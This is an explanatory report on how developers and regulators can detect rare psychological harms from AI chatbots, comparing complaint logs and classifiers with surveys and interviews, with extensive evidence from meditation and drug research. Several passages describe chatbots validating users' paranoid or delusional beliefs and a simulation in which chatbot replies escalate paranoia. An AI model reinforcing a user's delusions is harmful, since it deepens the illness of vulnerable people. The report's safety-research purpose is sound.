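# Passive monitoring and active inquiry for detecting rare psychological harms from AI products

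## What is the difference between waiting for reports of harm and asking about it?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Companion products, such as Character.AI and Replika, are chatbots sold for friendship or romance. Assistant products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose tools, though some people also confide in them. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, discusses the two together because an assistant that someone turns into a companion raises much the same concerns, including psychological distress, dependence and several deaths.

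A developer or regulator can learn about rare psychological harms from AI products in two ways. Passive monitoring relies on what an organisation receives or already holds, such as complaints, ratings and conversations it can scan automatically, without asking anyone about harm. Active inquiry means asking a defined group of people about harm, whether or not they have complained. Drug regulators make nearly the same distinction. *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medicines already on sale, sorts case reports into spontaneous and solicited ones. A field that relies only on passive monitoring can go a long time without knowing what it has missed. *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl et al., 2017) reports that more than three quarters of meditation studies did not actively assess adverse effects.

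### One user, four records

Dana, an invented 34-year-old user, opens an account with a chatbot in January to get help with job applications. In February her relationship ends, and she starts talking to the chatbot at night. She now sleeps five hours instead of seven. By April she has turned down so many invitations that two close friends have stopped inviting her. In May she begins to suspect that a former colleague is posting coded messages about her online. She pastes the posts into the chat, and the chatbot replies that the wording is odd. By the end of June she is certain that the messages are about her, and she sees almost nobody.

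The company's complaint log for those six months has one entry from Dana, about a double charge in March. She has no complaints about the conversations and gives many of them a thumbs-up.

The company also runs a classifier, a program that scans each conversation for signs of a given risk and flags the conversations that appear to show it. Dana's account has one flag, from a night in February when she wrote that she could not see the point of anything. The classifier did not flag her messages about the colleague, which look like ordinary questions about what somebody meant.

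In June the company emails a survey to a sample of users, and Dana fills it in. She answers no to a general question about bad experiences with the product. On a later page, she ticks poor sleep and seeing less of friends from a list of specific problems. The company didn't ask her these questions in January, so it cannot tell whether either problem is new. No item on the list resembles the coded messages.

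Suppose university researchers had also recruited her in January for a follow-up study, which measures the same people at two or more times. Their file would show that her sleep had fallen from seven hours to five, her meetings with friends had fallen from six a month to one, and her score on a scale of suspicious thinking had risen. This would be by far the most complete of the four records, but it still wouldn't establish whether the chatbot caused any of these changes, since a break-up can also make a person lose sleep and friends.

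### From a volunteered report to an interview

Ways of getting an account of harm from a person can be ranked by how much the person has to do unaided. A spontaneous report, which someone volunteers, requires the most. To make one, Dana would have to notice that something was wrong, attribute it to the chatbot, think it worth telling a company, and find the right form. A global question about whether she had any bad experience spares her the last two steps. A checklist covers specific experiences one by one, so she no longer has to recall and name them herself. An interview with an independent assessor, someone with no stake in the product, requires the least. The assessor can find out when the sleep trouble began, press on a vague answer, and pick up a belief that Dana does not regard as a problem.

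Meditation studies show how questions about harm can be worded. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave a global question and a checklist to 315 distressed undergraduates who had used a meditation app for two weeks. The global question asked how often, from never to frequently, they had had "challenging, difficult, or distressing experiences" as a result of meditating. The checklist then listed ten items, including trouble thinking clearly or making decisions. In *The feasibility and acceptability of an online mindfulness-based stress reduction program*, a trial protocol for people with chronic pain, the researchers plan to email participants the same checklist every week. The checklist also covers insomnia, anxiety and depersonalisation (a sense of detachment from oneself).

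Both wordings in the student trial ask people to judge the cause as well as report the experience, so people who don't connect a harm with the product won't report it. Dana would tick "poor sleep" but leave "poor sleep as a result of the chatbot" blank. If the researchers ask only about poor sleep, they collect every bad night anyone had for any reason, and then need another way to work out the cause.

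Interviews, at the upper end of the scale, are also expensive. A company can email a checklist to a million users but interview only a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

Classifier flags fit this scale badly. They count as passive monitoring because the company analyzes text it already holds without asking users how they are. Yet they require no initiative from the user and cover every conversation, which no survey does. They can also detect what a person tells nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety but attributed them to job hunting, so they could not have complained because they did not know there was anything to report.

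A flag is limited because it depends on what the user happens to type, and nobody follows it up with a question. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that current filters catch overt danger, such as explicit talk of suicide, but are relatively insensitive to early signs, such as a belief that grows slightly firmer with each exchange. Three of these authors work at Microsoft or Google DeepMind. Asking users questions is what makes an inquiry active, whatever technology is used. If a company had its chatbot ask a random sample of users set questions about sleep and friendships, that would be active inquiry, even though the answers would sit in the same logs that the classifier scans.

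### Terms for counting harm

An adverse event is a bad experience that occurs during or after use of a product, whatever its cause, while an adverse effect is one that the product caused. Beloborodova and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call the first an "adverse experience" and keep the word "effect" for cases with strong evidence of causation. Under the FDA guidance for medicines, an adverse event only has to follow the drug in time, while an adverse reaction requires that a causal link be at least "a reasonable possibility".

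For regulatory purposes, that guidance treats any spontaneously reported event as a reaction, even when the reporter has said nothing about the cause. This makes sense for a regulator that wants early warning, but it also means that spontaneous reports are only suspicions, and the number of reports is not a count of adverse effects.

The other terms are easiest to explain with one invented example. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and 5,000 of them develop severe insomnia over six months. Of these, 4,000 would have developed it anyway, and the product caused the other 1,000 cases.

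| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | The number of people exposed, without which a count of cases gives no rate | 20 complaints from 1,000,000 users is 2 per 100,000; from 10,000 users it would be 200 per 100,000 |
| Background rate | How often the same problem would occur among these people without the product | 4,000 cases in 1,000,000 people, or 0.4% |
| Capture rate | The share of all harmed people whom a given method finds | 20 of the 1,000 people whom the product harmed complain: 2% |
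| Sensitivity | The share of people with the problem whom a test marks | A screening test marks 4,000 of the 5,000 people with insomnia: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of people without the problem whom a test clears | The test clears 985,050 of the 995,000 others: 99% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of marked people who really have the problem | The test marks 13,950 people, and 4,000 of them have insomnia: 29% |

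Sensitivity is the share of harmed people a test identifies among those who take it, while capture rate is the share it identifies among all harmed people, including those who never take it. If a tenth of users answer a questionnaire with 80% sensitivity, it captures about 8% of the people harmed. This assumes that harmed users are as likely to answer as everyone else, and they may not be.

The 29% in the last row is low, despite the test's accuracy, because the problem is rare. Even 1% of 995,000 healthy people is nearly 10,000 false alarms. A test for insomnia also cannot distinguish the 1,000 cases that the product caused from the 4,000 that it did not, so somebody has to estimate the background rate.

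### The harms at issue, and what hides them

Five psychological harms recur in the literature. Delusional beliefs are false beliefs held against all evidence, and some writers use the label "AI psychosis" when chatbot use seems to trigger or strengthen them. A suicidal crisis is a period in which someone is in danger of acting on suicidal thoughts. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that the person struggles without it. The fourth harm, withdrawal from other people, often accompanies emotional dependence. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei named both, along with deepening loneliness, in testimony to a US House subcommittee (2025). The fifth is the worsening of an existing illness, such as psychosis, mania or social anxiety.

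The evidence that chatbots cause these harms is uneven. Two members of the Dohnány group treat patients in British mental health clinics and have met people with emerging psychosis and mania whose chatbot use followed the pattern in the press reports, though the group concedes that such anecdotes are little evidence of cause. To test whether a belief could escalate in conversation, the group ran 300 simulated exchanges of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. The experiment shows how a chatbot's replies can drift, but it included no humans, so it doesn't show how a person would respond to them.

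The list of five may be incomplete. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist John Torous notes that researchers have neither an agreed list of the harms AI causes nor methods for measuring them, and that the milder harms get little attention.

Three properties make these harms hard to find, and each limits a different method. One is rarity, which limits methods that examine people closely, because they can examine so few. If a harm affects one in a thousand users, a follow-up study of 500 users has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no one who suffers it. The study would need roughly 3,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Complaint logs and classifiers avoid this problem because they draw on the whole user base.

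A single survey or short trial can miss delayed harms, which appear weeks or months after use begins, or after it has stopped. A survey of Dana two weeks into her use of the chatbot would have found her writing job applications and sleeping well. The Congressional Research Service points out that most of what is known about these products comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Its briefing cites one study in which companion chatbots eased loneliness from moment to moment over a week, and another that describes a cycle in which lonely people use chatbots more and become lonelier. The same person could experience both effects in different months.

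A harm is subtle when each change is small, when it has an obvious innocent explanation, or when the person does not see it as a problem. Complaints and classifiers that look for open crisis both miss such harms. Delusions are the extreme case, because someone who holds one believes it is true and so sees no symptom to report.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. A harm that affected one in a thousand of them would affect 1.2 million people. OpenAI's figure in February was 900 million, so if complaints had risen by a third by December, the number of complaints per user would not have changed.

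Surveys give a better idea of what people do with chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center. About half of them use chatbots, and about a quarter do so every day. The most common use is searching for information (42% of adults), while 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Because only about half of adults use chatbots, that 10% is about one in five chatbot users.

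Young people confide in chatbots more than older people do. One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

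Dohnány and colleagues cite published estimates for companionship, emotional support and interpersonal advice that range from 2% to 24% of users. These estimates do not measure the same thing. Advice about anxiety is not companionship, and a person who once asked a chatbot how to get over an argument may or may not count it as emotional support. Dividing the same number of harmed people by the lowest estimate instead of the highest makes the rate of harm twelve times as high.

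## What did meditation research find when it began to ask?

In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association called for well-controlled studies of meditation's uses and dangers. Researchers then studied the benefits far more than the dangers. Forty years later, most meditation studies still left it to participants to tell a researcher or teacher when something had gone wrong.

Researchers occasionally asked meditators about adverse effects. Lindahl and colleagues, in *The varieties of contemplative experience*, describe a 1992 study in which Deane Shapiro questioned 27 long-term meditators on an intensive retreat, and 63% reported at least one adverse effect. Two had effects so bad that they stopped meditating, and one went to hospital with psychosis.

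Clinical trials gave a much lower figure. *The Safety of Mindfulness-Based Interventions* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed randomised trials of two standard courses, mindfulness-based stress reduction and mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, and found adverse events in about 1% of participants across 36 trials. It included only trials that reported monitoring adverse events, so the low figure isn't due to trials that didn't monitor harm at all.

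Trials that monitored for harm could still leave out milder events, such as a month of nightmares. *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020) points out that European and American rules require the people running a clinical trial to report only serious adverse events, meaning death, disability, a threat to life or a stay in hospital. For one trial with people prone to depression, the paper's tables list a death, a stroke, bleeding behind the eardrum and a suicide attempt. For another, the listed events include surgery and an alcohol overdose.

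Farias and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2019 and found 83 studies with data on adverse events. The pooled rate of adverse events was 3.7% in experimental studies, most of which tested short courses, and 33.2% in observational studies, which include the large surveys. They also give a combined rate of 8.3%, but it doesn't represent either group of studies.

Asking may not explain all of the ninefold gap, because the two sets of studies also covered different people. Trial participants have usually meditated for a few weeks, while survey respondents may have meditated for twenty years and often report on that whole period. Two surveys supplied 58% of the review's participants. People who have had bad experiences may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

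Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful starts with understanding how it can be harmful* states that fewer than 1% of nearly 7,000 studies measured adverse effects. This figure probably comes from the same review by Farias and colleagues, which started from 6,742 search results. Those results included duplicates, and not all were studies that could have measured harm, so the estimate that about a quarter of studies actively assessed harm is safer to use.

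### Forty-four questions after an eight-week course

Lindahl and colleagues worked out much of what a checklist should include by interviewing Western Buddhist practitioners, teachers and clinicians. They sorted the accounts into 59 kinds of experience in seven domains, from perception and emotion to the sense of self. The interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers went looking for difficult ones, but they gave later researchers specific experiences to ask about.

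Britton, Lindahl and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, put 44 such items to 96 people who had taken one of three versions of an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. Most were middle-aged women who wanted help with anxiety, depression or stress. The interviewer had no part in the treatment. For each item, the interviewer asked:

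- whether the experience had occurred;
- whether the person linked it to meditation practice;
- how long it had lasted;
- whether it felt pleasant or unpleasant, which the researchers call its valence;
- what it did to the person's ability to function.

Because of the follow-up questions, the researchers could report several rates instead of one.

| Level of severity | Share of the 96 | Approximate number of people |
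|---|---|---|
| Any side effect linked to meditation | 83% | 80 |
| At least one that felt unpleasant | 58% | 56 |
| At least one that impaired functioning | 37% | 36 |
| Lasting bad effects | 6% to 14% | 6 to 13 |

The 83% includes experiences that people found neutral or pleasant, so it is not a rate of harm. Comparing it with the 1% from the trials means comparing any noticeable effect with something close to a medical emergency. The 6% in the bottom row, which counts people whose functioning suffered for more than a month, is a fairer match and is still several times higher than 1%. It is also the least certain figure, because it is based on only about six people. Chance alone would allow a true rate from about 3% to 13%.

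The study had no comparison group, so the link to meditation rests on what participants themselves believed, which is open to dispute.

Many participants who reported adverse effects also reported that their depression had improved. Good average results and satisfied customers therefore cannot show that a course is harmless. Positive ratings cannot show that a chatbot is harmless either. Dana, for example, gave her conversations a thumbs-up while she was losing sleep and friends.

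### What the twenty-fold figure measures

The interviews that found 83% differed from the trials that found 1% in several ways. Participants answered questions instead of having to volunteer a complaint, the questions named particular experiences, and the conversation took place in private with someone other than the teacher. Each of these differences could raise the count by itself, and a company deciding how to look for harm would want to know which matters most.

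The literature tends to blur the line between unprompted reports and answers to open questions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, the psychologist Nicholas Van Dam describes an open question about side effects as "spontaneous reporting", although the question itself prompts the answer.

The same problem affects an easily repeated claim by Lindahl and colleagues that passive monitoring may underestimate the prevalence of adverse effects by more than 20-fold. Their source is a randomised trial by Bent, Padula and Avins (2006), *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*, which studied neither meditation nor passive monitoring. The researchers gave 214 men with enlarged prostates a placebo for a month and then asked about adverse events in one of three ways. The 20-fold figure comes from comparing the 238 events reported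 by men who received a checklist with the 11 reported by men who received a single open question.

The twenty-fold figure should not be used as a capture rate for complaints, about meditation or anything else. The trial asked all of these men, one group with a checklist and the other with open questions, so it did not measure how many would have complained without being asked. The ratio also counts events, so one man who ticked ten boxes counts ten times. If we count men instead, 77% of the checklist group reported something, against 14% of the open-question group, a ratio of between five and six. Since the pills were placebos, a drug cannot have caused the additional events.

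### Volunteered or asked

Drug research offers a much better measure of what people don't report unless asked. In *SSRI-Induced Sexual Dysfunction*, Montejo and colleagues (1997) followed 344 Spanish patients taking common antidepressants. Only 14% told their doctor about a sexual problem unprompted, but 58% reported one when the doctor asked directly. If direct questions found every case, unprompted reports had caught about a quarter of them.

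These were the same patients with the same doctors, which removes most of the doubts that comparisons between studies raise, but two remain. The doctors asked specifically about sexual function, so the result combines the effect of being asked at all with the effect of being asked about a specific topic. Sex is also an embarrassing subject, and patients might mention a headache more readily without being asked.

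A drug reaction that a patient mentions to a doctor still has to be reported to the authorities that collect spontaneous reports. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which compared the number of reports received with an estimate of how many reactions had occurred. The median study found that 94% went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

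That 94% means a capture rate of about 6%, which is the best-documented figure of its kind but does not apply directly to AI products. Most drug reports pass through a doctor or pharmacist, who may be too busy to file one or unsure that the drug caused the harm. A chatbot user can avoid that obstacle by complaining straight to the company, but then there is no professional involved who might recognise symptoms the user has missed.

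Meditation research has no study as clear-cut as the antidepressant one. The closest is a small trial from Quebec, which is also relevant to whether people speak up in front of others.

### Private journals and group sessions

For *Feasibility of a Virtual Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction Intervention* (2026), Ghai, Cavallo and colleagues assigned 30 people with chronic pain to an eight-week online course and 31 to no treatment. People on the course could report trouble in three ways. They kept a journal, in which the researchers had asked them to note any adverse events, and they could email the therapist at any time. The therapist also asked whether anyone had had difficulties, both at the start of each session and in group discussion.

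The journals contained 26 adverse events. The therapist received no reports by email and none in the sessions.

Most of the 26 were minor. Seven were fatigue during the exercises, and six were pain in people who already had chronic pain. Four were stress, agitation or impatience during yoga, and one was thirst. The list also includes two cases of dizziness and shortness of breath, and one flashback during a mindfulness exercise, which would presumably be relevant to a therapist.

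The result is striking, but it can't be credited entirely to privacy. Someone who had already written "tired during the exercises" in a journal had little reason to email about it or raise it in front of fourteen other people. Unlike the group question, the journal was also written, could be filled in soon after the session, and asked for adverse events by name. Comparing the journal with email roughly tests prompted against volunteered reports, and comparing it with the group sessions roughly tests private against public ones, but neither comparison isolates a single cause.

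Participants filled in only 164 of the 240 expected journal entries, and several lost access to their journals. Ten of the 30 participants dropped out before the assessment at the end of the course, for reasons that included significant pain, health problems and exhaustion. Ghai and colleagues did not systematically record the events' severity or duration, whether the course had caused them, or whether they had led anyone to leave. They recommend a structured reporting tool for future trials.

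If the researchers had relied only on email and the group question, they could have truthfully written that they monitored adverse events and found none. A review such as Wong's would then have counted the trial as safe.

Willoughby Britton, who led the 44-item study and also teaches mindfulness, says participants tend not to answer when a teacher asks the whole class about challenges. In the Brown University release, she says research shows that people report more honestly when someone other than the teacher asks them specific questions in private. Her advice is sensible, but it changes the asker, the wording and the setting all at once. To measure the effect of privacy alone, researchers would have to ask some meditators a question in a group and ask others the same question alone, and none of the studies here did that.

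### One general question or a list

The effect of wording is the best measured of the three, because several researchers have given the same people both a general question and a list. In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 American adults who had meditated, chosen to resemble the country's meditators in age, gender, ethnicity and experience.

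- 31.4% said they had had a challenging, difficult or distressing experience.
- 58.4% reported an adverse effect on a 30-item checklist, which also asked how intense each experience was, whether it was positive or negative, and whether it disrupted daily life.
- 78.3% ticked at least one item on another checklist, the Meditation-Related Adverse Effects Scale.
- 9.1% said that adverse effects had impaired their functioning.

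The general question identified 46% fewer cases than one checklist and 60% fewer than the other. Britton's group found a larger gap. Their open question, whether participants had had any "unexpected, unpleasant, adverse or challenging experiences" as a result of the practice, underestimated the rate from the full interview by 70%. Outside meditation, *Concordance in patient reported measures of opioid related side effects* shows that 98.9% of 182 patients on opioid painkillers reported a side effect on a checklist, while 53.6% mentioned one when they had to write it in themselves.

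These gaps are large, but they are two- or threefold, far less than twentyfold. Asking the general question still finds a substantial minority of cases, which waiting for complaints does not do.

A sceptic can answer that the general question filters out trivia more than it misses harm. In Van Dam's survey, 96.6% of people had had some unusual experience while meditating, and most people will tick something on a long enough list. The two checklists differ by twenty percentage points, so there is no single "true rate" for the general question to underestimate. The opioid study gives this view some support, because patients were more likely to mention side effects in their own words if they had rated them as frequent and bothersome. On this reading, 31.4% is the right answer to a different question, which is how many people were distressed.

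People can be harmed without feeling distressed. In Britton's study, people who felt dissociated, meaning emotionally flat or cut off, did not always mind. For someone with severe anxiety, it could even be a relief. Yet dissociation tended to predict more serious and longer-lasting impairment. A dissociated person could honestly answer no to a question about unpleasant experiences, and the filter would then have removed one of the most important cases.

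A survey makes this worse when it uses a general question to decide who gets the follow-up questions. For *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (2021), Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues asked 1,370 regular meditators whether they had ever had a particularly unpleasant experience that meditation might have caused. The 22% who said yes then rated its severity. Of the whole sample, 8.9% described a mild experience without consequences, 8.8% described a moderately distressing one, and 3.1% had needed to do something about it. Twelve people reported a very severe effect with lasting consequences, and three reported one that threatened their life or put them in hospital.

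Those last two groups make up 1.1% of the sample, far below the 6% to 14% with lasting bad effects in Britton's interviews. Part of the difference may arise because the survey showed the severity scale only to people who recognised the experience as unpleasant. The samples also differ, because Pauly and colleagues surveyed people who still meditated at least once a week, which left out anyone who had quit because of bad effects. Only 1,760 of the 11,143 people who opened the survey finished it.

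The sceptic is right that a count of ticked boxes exaggerates harm, but a shorter list would not solve that. Britton's interviewer used a better method, asking about specific experiences first and then about the consequences of each. Researchers can then pick out the severe cases from the long list instead of relying on a vague question to find them. There may still be few such cases. In the 2026 student app trials, Beloborodova and colleagues had to drop their planned analysis of impaired functioning because hardly anyone reported it.

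### Why people stay silent

Van Dam says open questions fall short partly because respondents may be unsure whether an experience was adverse and so leave it out. Whether an effect is adverse can depend on the circumstances. Britton compares this to the drowsiness caused by cold medicine, which is a nuisance in the morning but welcome at bedtime.

Some Zen teachers treat *makyō*, disturbing visions and sensations that arise during practice, as signs of progress. Tibetan traditions have a similar category that includes paranoia, fear and bodily pain along with bliss. However, the *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a Buddhist classic, lists fifty deceptive experiences and warns particularly about the pleasant ones, which can convince a meditator that he is making progress when he is not. According to Britton, modern therapists can make the same mistake when they dismiss a complaint or tell the patient that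 it means the treatment is working. The patient then regards the problem as progress and has no reason to report it as a side effect.

A chatbot could play that part by treating a user's growing suspicion as insight, which would give the user even less reason to think of the suspicion as a symptom.

Shame also keeps some people quiet. Someone who believes that meditation helps everybody may conclude after a bad experience that they are doing it badly. Van Dam feels the need to tell meditators that this isn't necessarily so, and that the practice may just not suit them.

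People's answers may also depend on who is asking. Lindahl and colleagues attribute much of the silence to authority and to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what answer the researcher wants. A student who likes the teacher may not want to disappoint them, and teachers tend to take a lack of complaints as a sign that all is well. Britton, who has been both a student and a teacher, says that enthusiasm and the wish to help can "become a kind of blindness".

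People withhold information even in medical consultations, which are about as private as conversations get. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,510 American adults about what they kept from their clinicians. Most had withheld at least one of seven kinds of medically relevant information, especially when they disagreed with the clinician's advice or had misunderstood it. The respondents were not a random sample of Americans, so the exact share is not a reliable national estimate.

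None of this research shows how much each reason contributes, and each calls for a different remedy. A checklist helps people who did not recognise the problem, but does little for those who are ashamed of it. An independent interviewer helps those who would rather not upset their teacher. An AI company could have its chatbot ask users about harm in private, at any hour and at almost no cost, but a user who has grown attached to the chatbot may be as reluctant to disappoint it as a student is to disappoint a teacher.

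## Does asking also turn up harms that the product did not cause?

Some researchers object that people blame meditation for troubles they would have had anyway. On this view, the high figures from checklists mostly measure existing distress among people who take up meditation.

Beloborodova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this objection. Besides the two-week trial with students, they analysed a four-week trial of the same app, the Healthy Minds Program, with distressed adults from all 50 US states.

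| What people reported | Students (315) | Adults (396) |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad experience, on the global question | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| At least one item on the checklist | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| At least one checklist item that they rated as distressing | Not asked | 18.4% |
| Any impaired functioning | 6.7% | About 3% |
| Impairment lasting more than a week | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The global question found fewer cases among the adults than among the students, partly because the researchers had rewritten it. They dropped the words "challenging" and "difficult", which can also describe harmless experiences such as learning a musical instrument, and asked only about distressing experiences that seemed to come from the app. But the checklist, whose wording had not changed, also gave a lower figure, so the adults probably did have fewer bad experiences. They were less anxious than the students at the start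 and meditated less, averaging 1.3 hours over four weeks compared with the students' 3.8 hours over two.

The middle row shows that the checklist picked up distress that the global question missed, which counts against the complaint that checklists only add trivia. Seventy-three adults ticked something that they then rated as distressing, nearly twice as many as reported distress on the global question. These counts don't show whether the app caused the distress.

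### The people who hardly meditated

The adults were not paid according to how much they used the app, and 47 of them did little or no guided meditation. Thirty-one completed only an introductory meditation of about five minutes, and 16 only listened to the app's lessons on well-being. These 47 reported bad experiences about as often as the other 349, and their depression and anxiety scores were not significantly more or less likely to worsen. Beloborodova and colleagues say this suggests that meditation did not cause the experiences.

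The group of 47 is too small to show that meditation had no effect. At the overall rate of 10%, about five of them would report distress on the global question, but chance alone could make that anywhere from one to nine. On the checklist, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 15 percentage points, so the comparison could have come out the same even if meditation had raised the rate by ten points.

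The researchers also did not randomly assign people to meditate. Someone who found the five-minute introduction upsetting and never tried another session would count as a non-meditator, so the comparison group could include distress that meditation caused. Others may have skipped the meditations because they already felt terrible. All 47 non-meditators had also used the app, and the global question asked about distress from the app, not from meditation. A lesson about self-image could upset someone who never meditated, and that person would be right to blame the app. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group and could not compare their figures with a base rate.

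Other evidence from the two trials points the same way. Among the students, time spent meditating made no difference to how often they reported bad experiences, but each additional standard deviation of depression at the start multiplied the odds of more frequent bad experiences by 2.4. Depression did not clearly predict bad experiences among the adults, but loneliness did in both trials. One would expect this pattern if people were blaming the app for troubles they already had, but also if meditation mainly upset vulnerable people. A few hours of practice is also a narrow range in which to look for an effect of dose. Britton's participants averaged over 32 hours during their course, and among them more practice was associated with more adverse effects.

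Randomised trials are better evidence about cause. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three trials of digital meditation programmes, with 343 to 2,315 participants each, in which people assigned to the programme were less likely to get worse on measures of depression or anxiety than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that such programmes do not worsen symptoms overall. It doesn't rule out harm to a minority, because a programme can prevent more cases of worsening than it causes. The researchers also did not set out to ask participants about distressing experiences in any of the three trials.

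The objection is still partly right, because a user's own opinion cannot establish that an adverse event was an adverse effect. Respondents used the checklist to report what had happened "as a result of meditation", and those who had done five minutes of it or none ticked items about as often as everyone else. Some of them were almost certainly wrong about the cause. A survey about what a chatbot has done to its users will have the same weakness.

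### What interviews take away

An interviewer can catch some of these mistakes. *Adverse or therapeutic?* (Hanssen, Scheepbouwer and colleagues, 2021) studied mindfulness-based cognitive therapy in Dutch patients with bipolar disorder. Every week the patients filled in a questionnaire covering 12 kinds of bad experience. Of the 58 who returned it, 29 reported at least one. The researchers interviewed 26 of those 29 for 30 to 90 minutes and concluded that the therapy was not responsible in seven cases, including one of pain from a broken leg. Excluding those cases lowered the rate from 50% to 38%.

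So the researchers did not confirm about a quarter of the reports they checked. The corrected figure is still uncertain because some interviews took place a year after the course, the verdict depended on what patients remembered and believed, and the 38% includes three patients whom nobody interviewed. One of the three had died by suicide five months after the course. The ethics committee judged the death unrelated, but nobody can know what would have happened to that person without the course.

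The trial also had a randomised comparison group of 72 patients who received only their usual care. Of these, 32% reported adverse events, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 38% because the researchers asked this group a different question, whether they had had any undesirable medical incident. The answers were mostly physical illness or pain, such as flu and migraine, and side effects of medication. If both groups had filled in the same questionnaire, the difference between them would have been an estimate of what the course itself caused.

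Patients who dropped out did not hand in their questionnaires, so the study may also have missed some harm. At least one dropped out because of a depressive episode that began during the course.

People can also fail to blame a product that has harmed them. As evidence of overreporting, Hanssen and colleagues cite a finding that 67% of people on a mindfulness course had unpleasant experiences but only 2 to 7% considered them harmful. The original study, *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2020), is less reassuring. It surveyed 84 schoolteachers and 74 Oxford students who had taken an eight-week course. About two-thirds reported unpleasant experiences, which most found at worst somewhat upsetting, and between 3% and 7% said the course had harmed them. The 2 to 7% that Hanssen and colleagues cite is instead the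 share of people whose scores on symptom questionnaires had become reliably worse.

Only one person both reported harm and had worse scores. All seven teachers whose anxiety or depression had worsened said the course had been "not at all" harmful. With so few cases, we would expect an overlap of about one even if feeling harmed and getting worse were unrelated.

Some of the people who got worse probably did so for reasons unrelated to the course, but Baer's team had no control group and could not say how many. Some of those who reported harm partly retracted it in their comments. One teacher who had rated the course "somewhat" harmful wrote that the difficulties were "in no way harmful or damaging". Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people err in only one direction when they judge whether the course harmed them.

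### Questions that help to separate the two

Baer and colleagues defined harm for their participants as being "worse off, in any way, after the course" than they would have been without it. This is the right definition of an adverse effect, but it requires participants to guess how they would have fared without the course. Researchers can make this comparison better by asking users about sleep, mood and friendships without mentioning a cause, then asking similar people who don't use the product the same questions and comparing the rates. If 30% of users and 27% of non-users report new insomnia, the product may account for the difference of three percentage points.

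Such a comparison would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 27% and 30%. Random assignment, which some chatbot trials have used, also deals with the possibility that people who choose to use a chatbot were already sleeping worse.

Separate questions about distress, impairment and duration, like those in Britton's interviews, don't show what caused a harm, but a company can use the answers to choose the few people to interview.

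Researchers can also ask about the opposite of each bad experience. Beloborodova's team asked the adults whether their sleep had seemed more refreshing and whether they had felt closer to other people. Nearly 94% credited the app with positive experiences, and 86% said that these had made them more capable of functioning. On average, they had meditated for little more than an hour. People seem at least as willing to credit an app as to blame it. In the small Quebec trial that used private journals, Ghai and colleagues recorded 41 positive events alongside the 26 adverse ones. Twelve of the positive events were reduced or better-controlled pain, while six of the adverse ones were pain during the exercises.

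If as many users report better sleep as report worse sleep, ordinary fluctuation is a plausible explanation for both, but the product could also be helping some people sleep and keeping others awake. A company shouldn't subtract the good reports from the bad and publish the result, because one user's better sleep doesn't make up for another's psychosis.

### Does the problem stop with use and return with it?

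Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom often stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away (dechallenge), and sometimes restart it to see whether the symptom comes back (rechallenge). The method suits problems that come and go quickly. A user who suspects that a chatbot is ruining her sleep could spend two weeks with it and two weeks without it, and repeat this several times, preferably tossing a coin each time to decide which comes first. If she consistently sleeps better in the weeks without the chatbot, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

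Published cases of psychosis in chatbot users rarely allow such a clean test. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman whose chatbot had encouraged her delusions. The delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication, but three months later she became psychotic again. She was still using chatbots immersively, and she had also stopped the antipsychotic and resumed prescription stimulants. Any of the three, alone or together, could explain the relapse, so it is not a clear rechallenge with the chatbot.

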